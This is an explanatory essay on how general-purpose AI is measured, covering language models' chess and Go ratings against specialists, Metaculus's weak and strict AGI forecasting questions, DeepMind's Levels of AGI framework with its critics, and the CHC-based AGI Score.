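In chess, general-purpose language models have improved but remain far behind specialists. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated Elo ratings for several models. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many points in their games. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 2071, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast online games. Both companies have since released newer models.

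Bhaskar and colleagues' own system, QUEEN, reached a rating of 2697. It combines a small language model with a network from the chess program Leela, so it is not a generalist that taught itself chess. The language model rates only 514 without the chess network, which rates 2987 alone (Novaknown, *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo*, 2026).

Elo has no zero for random play, so these ratings do not convert directly into a normalised score. They do predict how many points one player should take from another:

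expected share of points = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Gemini is rated 786 points below the Leela network and would be expected to score about 1% against it, compared with 50% for an equal player. The network plays without searching ahead, and full chess programs are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3444 for Leela and 3652 for Stockfish, another leading program, but these come from a separate list for chess programs and are not directly comparable with Gemini's.

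The choice of opponents can change a rating by hundreds of points. *CHSM8* (2026) used 200 games against a weakened version of Stockfish to rate QUEEN at 2354, which is 343 points below the rating from Bhaskar and colleagues.

The gap between a generalist and a specialist can look much smaller when the specialist is weak. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) tested models on choosing the correct move in the board game Go. The best existing general model, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was correct in 34.3% of positions, while the weakest Go network, which plays at beginner level, was correct in 67.4%. Claude's score is 51% of the network's, so it would narrowly pass a bar set at half the specialist's score.

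Some newer tests of language models do not include specialists. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking of language models across ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. The models play only one another, and the weakest model in a release sets the zero point, so if every model improved by the same amount, their ratings would stay the same.

Researchers have worked out perfect play for two of the ten games, checkers and Four in a Row. These games would allow a fixed baseline, because no future specialist could play better.

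## Metaculus's four tests for a weakly general AI

The teams that built Gato, JAT and SIMA also chose the tasks and baselines for judging them. Forecasters need tests fixed in advance. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asked users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, when a single AI system would first be able to pass four particular tests.

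The question opened on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives the criteria as they stood in March 2023. The system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test reliably, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language understanding
- match the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
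- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Anthony described all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. That understates the difficulty of the SAT test, which requires a 75th-percentile score that about three-quarters of students who take the exam don't reach.

The system must pass all four tests. It must also be "unified", meaning, for example, that it can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a game. This requirement stops a developer from packaging a chatbot with a separate Atari program and calling the result one system. Greene made a similar complaint about Gato, calling it a bundle of narrow models.

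Metaculus can resolve the question after a demonstration, or after the developers confidently and credibly state that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first described the system in public, so the question could resolve to a date in the past.

### The conversation test

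In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, describes the 2018 final, which had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, each judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one person. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The 2018 winner, Mitsuku, received the bronze medal and fell far short of silver.

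Even a perfect imitation of a person would often fail. If the judges can only guess, each has a 50% chance of choosing the program as the human. The guesses of four judges can turn out in 16 equally likely ways. In one of them the program fools nobody, and in four it fools only one judge.

chance of silver = 1 − (1 + 4) / 16 = 11/16, or about 69%

A program that nobody could tell from a person would therefore miss the medal in nearly a third of contests, and the criteria do not define passing "reliably" in that case.

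The post calls this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weakness can keep probing it. A program must also hide abilities that exceed a person's. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say "no idea", so an exact figure would reveal that the judge was talking to a machine.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, counted GPT-4.5 as having passed an equivalent of the Loebner test (Blockchain.News, *Metacalculus Bet Update*, 2026). But each conversation in Jones and Bergen's study lasted five minutes, a fifth of the time a Loebner judge had. Metaculus's administrators have also said they expect an adversarial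 test with reasonably well-informed judges.

The organisers of the Loebner Prize dropped the judges in 2019 and then stopped holding the contest. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as ambiguous. Another, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had a forecast of 60% and was still unresolved in December 2024. The weakly general question requires only a Loebner-type test, so another organiser could run one, but there is no longer a yearly contest that would produce a result.

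### The language and mathematics tests

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by knowing how the world works. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. In 2020 these schemas looked like a good test of common sense, because grammar alone does not give the answer.

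Mollick credited GPT-3, from 2020, with passing this test, which is probably too early. On WinoGrande, the question's example dataset, OpenAI reported 77.7% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, both below the 90% bar. Models have improved so much since then that this bar is unlikely to be what keeps the question from resolving.

The required SAT score was 600 out of 800 in 2016, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700. But OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text, with images only where a question needed them, while the Metaculus criterion allows only images of the pages. Current models can read a photographed page, so that condition should no longer be much of an obstacle.

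The limit on training data is more of a problem. A trader in Manifold's prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* guessed that every current language model has SAT questions in its training data, and that nobody would bother to remove them to satisfy Metaculus. The limit is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by remembering answers. But if applied strictly, it could now exclude a model that would do just as well on a new exam.

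### Montezuma's Revenge

The player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of keys, doors and deadly traps. Random exploration fails in this game, so a system has to explore deliberately, and the 100-hour limit means it must also learn quickly. At 60 frames per second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. Kapturowski and colleagues' fast-learning agent used up to 18 times that many frames on each game.

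Even recent specialist systems usually fail to reach every room within the limit on playing time. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports results for Go-Explore, a method that records places it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Go-Explore reached all 24 rooms of the first level in 62% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours. A new variant did about as well, succeeding in 60% of runs with a median of 43 million frames.

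There is much less evidence about general-purpose models. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote programs to play Atari games. One run reached 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, but the program mostly carried out a fixed series of 86 moves without reacting to the screen. It is also unclear whether such a result could count, because the model wrote a program to play the game instead of playing it directly, and the rule about unified systems does not cover that case.

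People tend to choose Pokémon when they want to see a current model play a game. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after several months of play, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. These results are encouraging for the Atari test, but a player must time jumps correctly to survive in Montezuma's Revenge, whereas Pokémon battles wait for the player to choose a move.

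In February 2026, Mollick considered the Atari game the only one of the four tests that AI had not yet passed. Around the time of GPT-4, a commenter in the online discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible* had joked that a system built for text might fail to qualify only because it could not play this game.

### The stricter question

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a companion question about the first "general AI system", without the word "weakly". Its tests need only be possible for some people. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy from March 2026. The system must:

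- pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects
- solve at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

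Metaculus seems to have relaxed the third test. An older LessWrong post, which Longterm Wiki quotes, gives a version that also required at least 75% in every MMLU subject. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last would have failed that version, but its average of 94% is enough to pass the March 2026 version.

The conversation and model car tests each require only one demonstration, which avoids the difficulty with "reliably". According to Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a committee of the question's author and two experts can also resolve it by majority vote.

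The model car test differs most clearly in kind from the four weaker tests, none of which involves a physical body. A system that could do any office job might still be unable to assemble the car. Others doubt that the stricter question is strict enough. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76%. Its creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still qualify. Nostalgebraist had raised much the same objection to calling Gato AGI.

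### Why the forecasts moved

The table shows the community's median forecast for each question, the date by which forecasters collectively gave a 50% chance of success.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Stricter question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
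| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The median for weakly general AI shifted more in earlier years, moving from about 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 by July 2023, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported. The obvious explanation is that forecasters changed their minds about AI as language models went from a curiosity to passing university entrance exams. The group of forecasters also changed, growing from about 20 to 747.

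The forecast's move from early 2027 to mid-2028 is harder to explain, because AI was improving quickly at the time. Part of the move comes from dates passing without success. In June 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of success by 20 November 2025, 50% by February 2027 and 75% by December 2029. Suppose they ruled out the dates up to 20 November once those had passed, and changed nothing else. Their new median would be the old 62.5% mark, halfway through the remaining 75%. If the probability is spread evenly between February 2027 and December 2029, that mark falls around July 2028, very close to the actual forecast in June 2026.

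Forecasters probably moved the weaker question's date back because they doubted that anyone would meet its exact wording, even though they expected capable systems soon. If they had thought AI was slowing down, they would have moved the companion question's date back too. Instead, its median moved nine months earlier between October 2025 and March 2026, despite its harder requirements. The trader who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 also doubted that the wording would be met, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

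Between 20 June and 26 July 2026, the median forecast for the weaker question moved more than nine months earlier. Users added 65 comments in that time. The change could be due to stronger models, a growing expectation that somebody would run the Atari test, or a growing expectation that the panel would be lenient. The median alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

In July, users expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general system. Adding this to the September 2027 median for that system gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the stricter question. Adding medians from different groups of forecasters is not rigorous, but few people can expect superintelligence to arrive before an AI can assemble a model car. Many forecasters probably treat "weakly general AI" as a broad idea in one of the two questions about it and as four literal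 tests in the other.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Such a general statement does not resolve either question, because the developers would have to say that the system meets the listed criteria. There is no sign that either question has resolved since. A copy of the Metaculus page from 26 October still lists both as open, but it gives exactly the same forecast dates as in July, so it is probably out of date and does not show how forecasters reacted to Astra.

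### The least studied test sets the date

When a system must pass every test, the date of success is the date it passes the last one. Like the worst-game scores that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues favoured for Atari, this requirement exposes a serious gap that an average would hide.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran their agent on all 57 games, but nobody is obliged to run Metaculus's four tests. A test that nobody has run delays the question's resolution as much as one that every model fails, and each additional test makes a delay more likely. If each of four independent tests had an 80% chance of producing an accepted pass by some date, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

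The tests that researchers care about most therefore have the least influence on the date. Developers kept measuring language and mathematics because those results mattered to their customers and rivals, and models soon came near or exceeded the required scores. Interest in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, came mainly from specialists in reinforcement learning. Anthony (2017) had asked about the game on its own in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?*, and the last forecast before that question closed in 2018 was June 2019. In 2020 the game was a natural choice for a test of learning. Six years later, a forecast that depends on the game is partly a forecast of whether anyone will test a current model on it.

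Manifold's market on weak AGI avoided this problem by relying on industry experts' judgement instead of the literal criteria. Its traders disliked that too. One called the rule very vague, and another compared asking the experts to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

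## DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Researchers can divide the path to AGI into stages, although forecasters need a single arrival date. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (November 2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed a grid that rates a system's performance separately from its generality. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI two decades earlier.

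DeepMind's researchers modelled their levels of AGI on the standard levels of driving automation, which let regulators discuss partly self-driving cars without settling when a car is "autonomous". They also reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew some principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works or whether it is conscious. It should cover cognitive tasks but not require a robot body or real-world deployment.

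### The grid

Performance means how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality means the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality:

| Level | Bar | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
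| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
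| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues thought Level 2, "Competent AGI", was closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

A system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, so it can do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall. These ratings were approximate because there was no standard set of tasks for testing the models.

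### "Emerging AGI" and "subhuman AGI"

The Emerging row gives a formal place to a system that is general but weak. Kokotajlo and Udell had used "subhuman AGI" for the same purpose, but the two terms differ on almost every point:

| | Emerging AGI | Subhuman AGI, as applied to Gato |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | A wide range of non-physical tasks | 604 tasks, nearly all of them control tasks |
| Baseline | An unskilled human | Other AI models or, in Udell's footnote, a typical human |
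| Bar | Equal or somewhat better | Reasonably good or, in the footnote, modestly below |
| Counting rule | Most tasks | None stated; the evidence was over 450 passes |
| Learning new skills | Part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

The choice of baseline matters most. An Emerging system performs at least as well as an unskilled person, so it is subhuman only by comparison with people who have the relevant skill. The grid has no level for a system that is subhuman in the plain sense, one that can attempt almost any task but does most of them worse than an unskilled person. Such a system would fall short of Level 1, and Level 0 is for things that are not AI.

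The "unskilled human" standard is also much harder to meet on some tasks than on others. Someone who knows no Portuguese scores roughly zero at translating it, so almost any attempt by a machine is at least as good. But nearly everyone can say what is happening in a photograph, so a system must do that task well to match an unskilled person. The upper limit of the Emerging level is vague too. A system at the 45th percentile of skilled translators is far more than "somewhat better" than someone who cannot translate, but it must count as Emerging because it has not reached Level 2.

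Gato does not appear in the grid. It would be hard to place, because Reed and colleagues published human scores for only a small share of its tasks, and Gato needed fine-tuning to learn new tasks.

### Who counts as skilled

From Level 2 up, the level a system reaches depends on whom it is compared with. Suppose a representative sample of 1,000 adults from one country takes a test in translating Portuguese into English. Only 100 of them know both languages, and ten of those are professional translators. An AI system takes the same test and outscores 930 of the 1,000 adults, but only 30 of the 100 who know both languages and none of the ten professionals.

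| Baseline | People the system beats | Percentile | Highest bar reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 930 of 1,000 | 93rd | Expert |
| Adults who know both languages | 30 of 100 | 30th | Emerging |
| Professional translators | 0 of 10 | 0 | Emerging |

The system's translations are the same in every row. If a system beats everyone who lacks the skill, its two percentiles are related by a simple formula:

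percentile among all adults = share without the skill + share with the skill × percentile among the skilled

Here that is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. Because so few adults can translate, a system could reach the 90th percentile of all adults without outperforming anyone who can.

Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, they would use adults who are literate and fluent in English. By analogy, the second row of the table is the right one for translation. But the rule does not set a minimum level of skill. For programming, the baseline could be everyone who has finished a beginners' course, or only people who write software for a living. A system might be Expert by the first standard and below Competent by the second.

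"Levels of AGI" does not always follow its rule of comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because DALL-E 2 makes better images than most people can draw. That comparison is with everybody, as in the first row of the table. DALL-E 2 might have received a lower rating if it had been compared only with adults who can draw well. DeepMind's later test protocol, by Burnell and colleagues, drops the requirement for task-specific skill and uses a broad sample of educated adults.

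A system's rating also depends on the test conditions. Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in the baseline may use tools, and suggested that the answer might depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they thought the useful comparison was with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. They also noted that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work.

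### How many tasks are "most"

Morris and colleagues defined each level by performance on "most" cognitive tasks but did not list them. They said that compiling a list was very complex and needed people from many organisations and disciplines, but that it should include language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills and creativity. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers would keep adding tasks to, because nobody can list everything a general system might do.

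"Levels of AGI" also leaves open the share of tasks a system must pass. It says a system can be assumed to have a level if it passes the majority of the benchmark at that level. A few lines later, it says the required share will likely be very high, though probably short of 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything.

Those two statements set very different thresholds. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, and a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 13 of them. It is Competent AGI if a simple majority is enough, but remains Emerging AGI if it must pass 90%, or 18 tasks.

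Morris and colleagues wrote that testers can show a system has not reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Critics could keep finding such tasks for a long time, but Morris and colleagues replied that the remaining failures eventually become too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. That is sensible, but the framework does not specify who should judge which failures are unusual.

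*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI by how well they can settle a dispute, rates the framework highly for treating generality explicitly. It gives only partial credit for testability, because the framework sets requirements for future benchmarks but does not supply a test that someone could run. It also finds that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

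Choosing the tasks also involves a value judgement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) discusses the framework among definitions that start from a seemingly neutral aim, in this case a common language for comparing models. But Morris and colleagues wanted tasks that people value economically, socially or artistically. People disagree about which tasks those are, so two groups of testers could follow the same principle and produce different benchmarks.

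The learning requirement raises a similar problem. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use. They include this ability in the heading of the general column, and suggest testing it together with whether a system knows when to ask for help and understands what other people think. But they leave open whether a system must always pass such tasks.

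A system could fail at learning and still pass most tasks if learning is only one item among many. If learning is compulsory, placing ChatGPT and the other systems on the grid in 2023 required evidence that they could learn, and the grid included none. Those models could learn from examples in a prompt, but Gwern and the critics of Gato already disagreed about whether that is enough when the weights don't change.

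### Generality as a matter of degree

The grid divides performance finely but sorts every system into narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general an agent is to forecast its effects. A fault in a specialised agent is likely to stay within one field, whereas a general agent can spread problems across many. They proposed five levels of generality above zero:

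| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | – |
| G.1 | Master one task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Operate successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Operate successfully in most human cognitive domains | – |
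| G.5 | Do all human cognitive tasks | – |

The objection applies more to the grid than to the definition behind it, because Morris and colleagues defined generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower. The extra levels usefully separate a car that handles all of driving from a program that plays one board game, although both would be narrow in DeepMind's grid.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not say how well an agent must perform to "master" a task or "operate successfully" in a domain. Gato worked with games, robots and text, so it could be at G.3. But its conversation was poor and it fell well short of the experts on many games, so a strict tester could rate it below even G.2. A scale that separates breadth from skill still needs a threshold for how much skill makes a task count.

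G.3 is also very wide. It includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which could operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record the difference on three other scales, rating Claude one level higher for autonomy, effect on the environment and goal complexity.

Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, had already put a "Broad" column between DeepMind's two columns. It covers systems that match the 90th percentile of skilled adults in at least one field and equal an unskilled person at nearly everything else. They thought some medical language models were close to this. The next stage requires expert-level skill in about 20% of everyday tasks, and the one after that in about 90%. The 20% threshold has a weak basis, because they took it from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that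 a fifth of the causes produce most of the effects.

Adding levels helps only if everyone measures the same thing. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of inputs and outputs, and performance on tasks or data that were not available in training. Gato would rank high on the first two and low on the third, so its place on a single scale would depend on which meaning the tester used.

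### The claim that AGI had already arrived

Shortly before the DeepMind paper appeared, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist and fellow at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that generality alone was enough for a system to count as AGI. They wrote that language models such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude would one day be recognised as the first true examples of AGI.

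Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because, unlike earlier machines, it could run programs with loops and conditional instructions. The two argued that invented citations and arithmetic mistakes similarly did not disqualify the models as AGI. They added that people make many of the same errors, and that a system without any flaws would be a superintelligence.

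They described five kinds of generality: topics, tasks, types of input and output, languages, and "instructability". Instructability mattered most because it meant the model's range was no longer limited to what its designers had planned. A user could describe a new task in words, or show a few examples, and the model would attempt it.

The same argument excludes Gato. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that a system is narrow if engineers chose its tasks in advance, even if there are many, and DeepMind's engineers chose all of Gato's. This standard sets a low bar for skill but a higher bar for breadth than counting the 450 tasks Gato passed.

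In their paper, Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but held that it must come with some measure of performance. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet good enough at those tasks for its generality to count. They placed the essay's idea of AGI in the Emerging row.

The two positions differ less than the essay's title suggests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also considered performance, claiming that the models could do almost any information task "competently", and they wanted a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The dispute is largely about whether competence means making a usable attempt or matching the median skilled adult. The 2023 models could make usable attempts at a very wide range of tasks, but Morris and colleagues found that they reached the skilled-adult median in only a few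 areas.

The ENIAC comparison also has a weakness. A slow computer running a correct program still reaches the right answer, but a language model that is unreliable at a task can give a wrong answer however long the user waits. Its failures reduce the range of work people can trust it with, so its reliability is part of its generality.

Other critics were blunter. Gary Marcus had rejected de Freitas's claims for Gato the year before. His *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) treated the essay as the latest in a long line of premature announcements, going back to a 1960s belief that computer vision could be solved in a summer. The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) called the claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". Past failed predictions are a reason for caution, but they do not show that this one was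 wrong.

The position still has supporters. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that a later *Nature* commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks concluded that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

### Placements since 2023

In September 2025, Morris and colleagues at DeepMind revised the framework. They renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but did not move any system to a different level. The revised grid still listed ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as Emerging AGI and marked every higher general level as not yet achieved. Developers have long since replaced the models those placements describe, so the placements don't show the level of current models.

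In January 2026 several DeepMind researchers turned to the uneven abilities that the levels can hide. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged if its strengths and weaknesses form a different pattern from those of people. They measure each ability by how far the model is from the human average, in units of the normal spread among people:

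z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one enormous lead cannot dominate the results. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks. Their worked example has only two tests, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles:

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
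|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Mean z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better and smoother, mainly because it improved so much on the puzzles. The older model did worse than most people on one of the two tests, but its mean z-score was still above the human level, so an average would have hidden this weakness.

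Even a weak model can have a jaggedness index of zero, for example if it scores two standard deviations below people on every task. An index of zero together with a low mean would describe a uniformly subhuman system.

Morris and colleagues did not convert these scores into levels, but the levels can be estimated by assuming that human scores follow a normal distribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be at about the 98th percentile in mathematics (Expert) and the 15th on the puzzles (below Competent). Gemini 3 Pro would be at about the 99th and the 68th, so it would reach at least Competent on both. Two tests are far too few to judge generality. The human baselines also differ, since the mathematics baseline comes from contest entrants, whom the paper treats as experts, and the puzzle baseline comes from a more ordinary group.

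The example also shows that a test can be too easy to measure the higher levels. A perfect score on the puzzles gives a z-score of (100 − 64.2) / 22.8, or 1.57, which is about the 94th percentile, so no system could reach Level 4 on that test by this method.

The 2026 paper also describes the levels differently. In 2023, a system's level was the performance it achieved on most tasks. Morris and colleagues now call the level the "floor" of the system's general capability, with its strengths as spikes above it. If the floor is the lowest score on any task, this rule is much stricter, because one serious weakness would keep a system at a low level however many other tasks it passed. However, they do not define the floor that exactly, and in places they allow for valleys below it.

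The result would depend heavily on how finely testers divide abilities. Morris and colleagues mention psychological theories with ten to twenty broad abilities, an American list of 232 work activities and a European list of about 14,000 skills. A system is much more likely to have a very low score somewhere among 14,000 skills than among ten abilities. Morris and colleagues think a model whose weakest abilities are still Emerging is less likely to have large effects on society, even if it is very strong in a few areas. But they leave open whether a model whose weakest abilities are Competent, and which is very strong in the right areas, could bring changes people expected only at higher levels.

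## Scoring AI on batteries of human cognitive tests

DeepMind's levels require a system to match people on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks. Psychologists have spent more than a century building such lists to test people, and two groups of AI researchers have drawn on these lists. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a single score out of 100%. The later DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues gives ten separate results and no total.

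### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence. The model is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at remembering strings of digits are usually also good at remembering lists of words, psychologists using this method attribute both to one underlying ability.

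The CHC model has three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the broad layer and made each worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
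|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from visual and auditory processing. GPT-4 could not handle images or sound in the form that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.

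Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Testers run these tests in a new session with external tools switched off, after the system has had other experiences equivalent to two days or a week. In one example, the system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot 48 hours later. GPT-5 stopped learning when its training ended and kept no memory of earlier sessions, so it could not pass.

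In August 2026 the project's website, by Hendrycks and colleagues, listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. When Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, responded to a claim that AGI had arrived, he cited a different test, a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

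### How a system earns points

Each of the ten abilities consists of smaller ones, and the rules for earning points vary:

- **Science (2 points).** The tests are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for university credit. A system gets one point for top marks in one subject out of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points for top marks in at least two. It can therefore fail chemistry and still get full marks.
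- **Induction (4 points).** The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which the player works out a pattern of shapes and picks the missing piece. Testers give it once in pictures and once in words. For each version, a system gets nothing if it falls below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points from there.
- **Visual reasoning (2 points).** A system must score above 80% on each of five tests, which include mentally rotating objects and reading clocks. Otherwise it gets nothing.
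- **Avoiding hallucinations (4 points).** A system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet. Again, it gets all the points or none.

Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient. They expect graders to try their own examples too, and accept that different graders may reach different totals.

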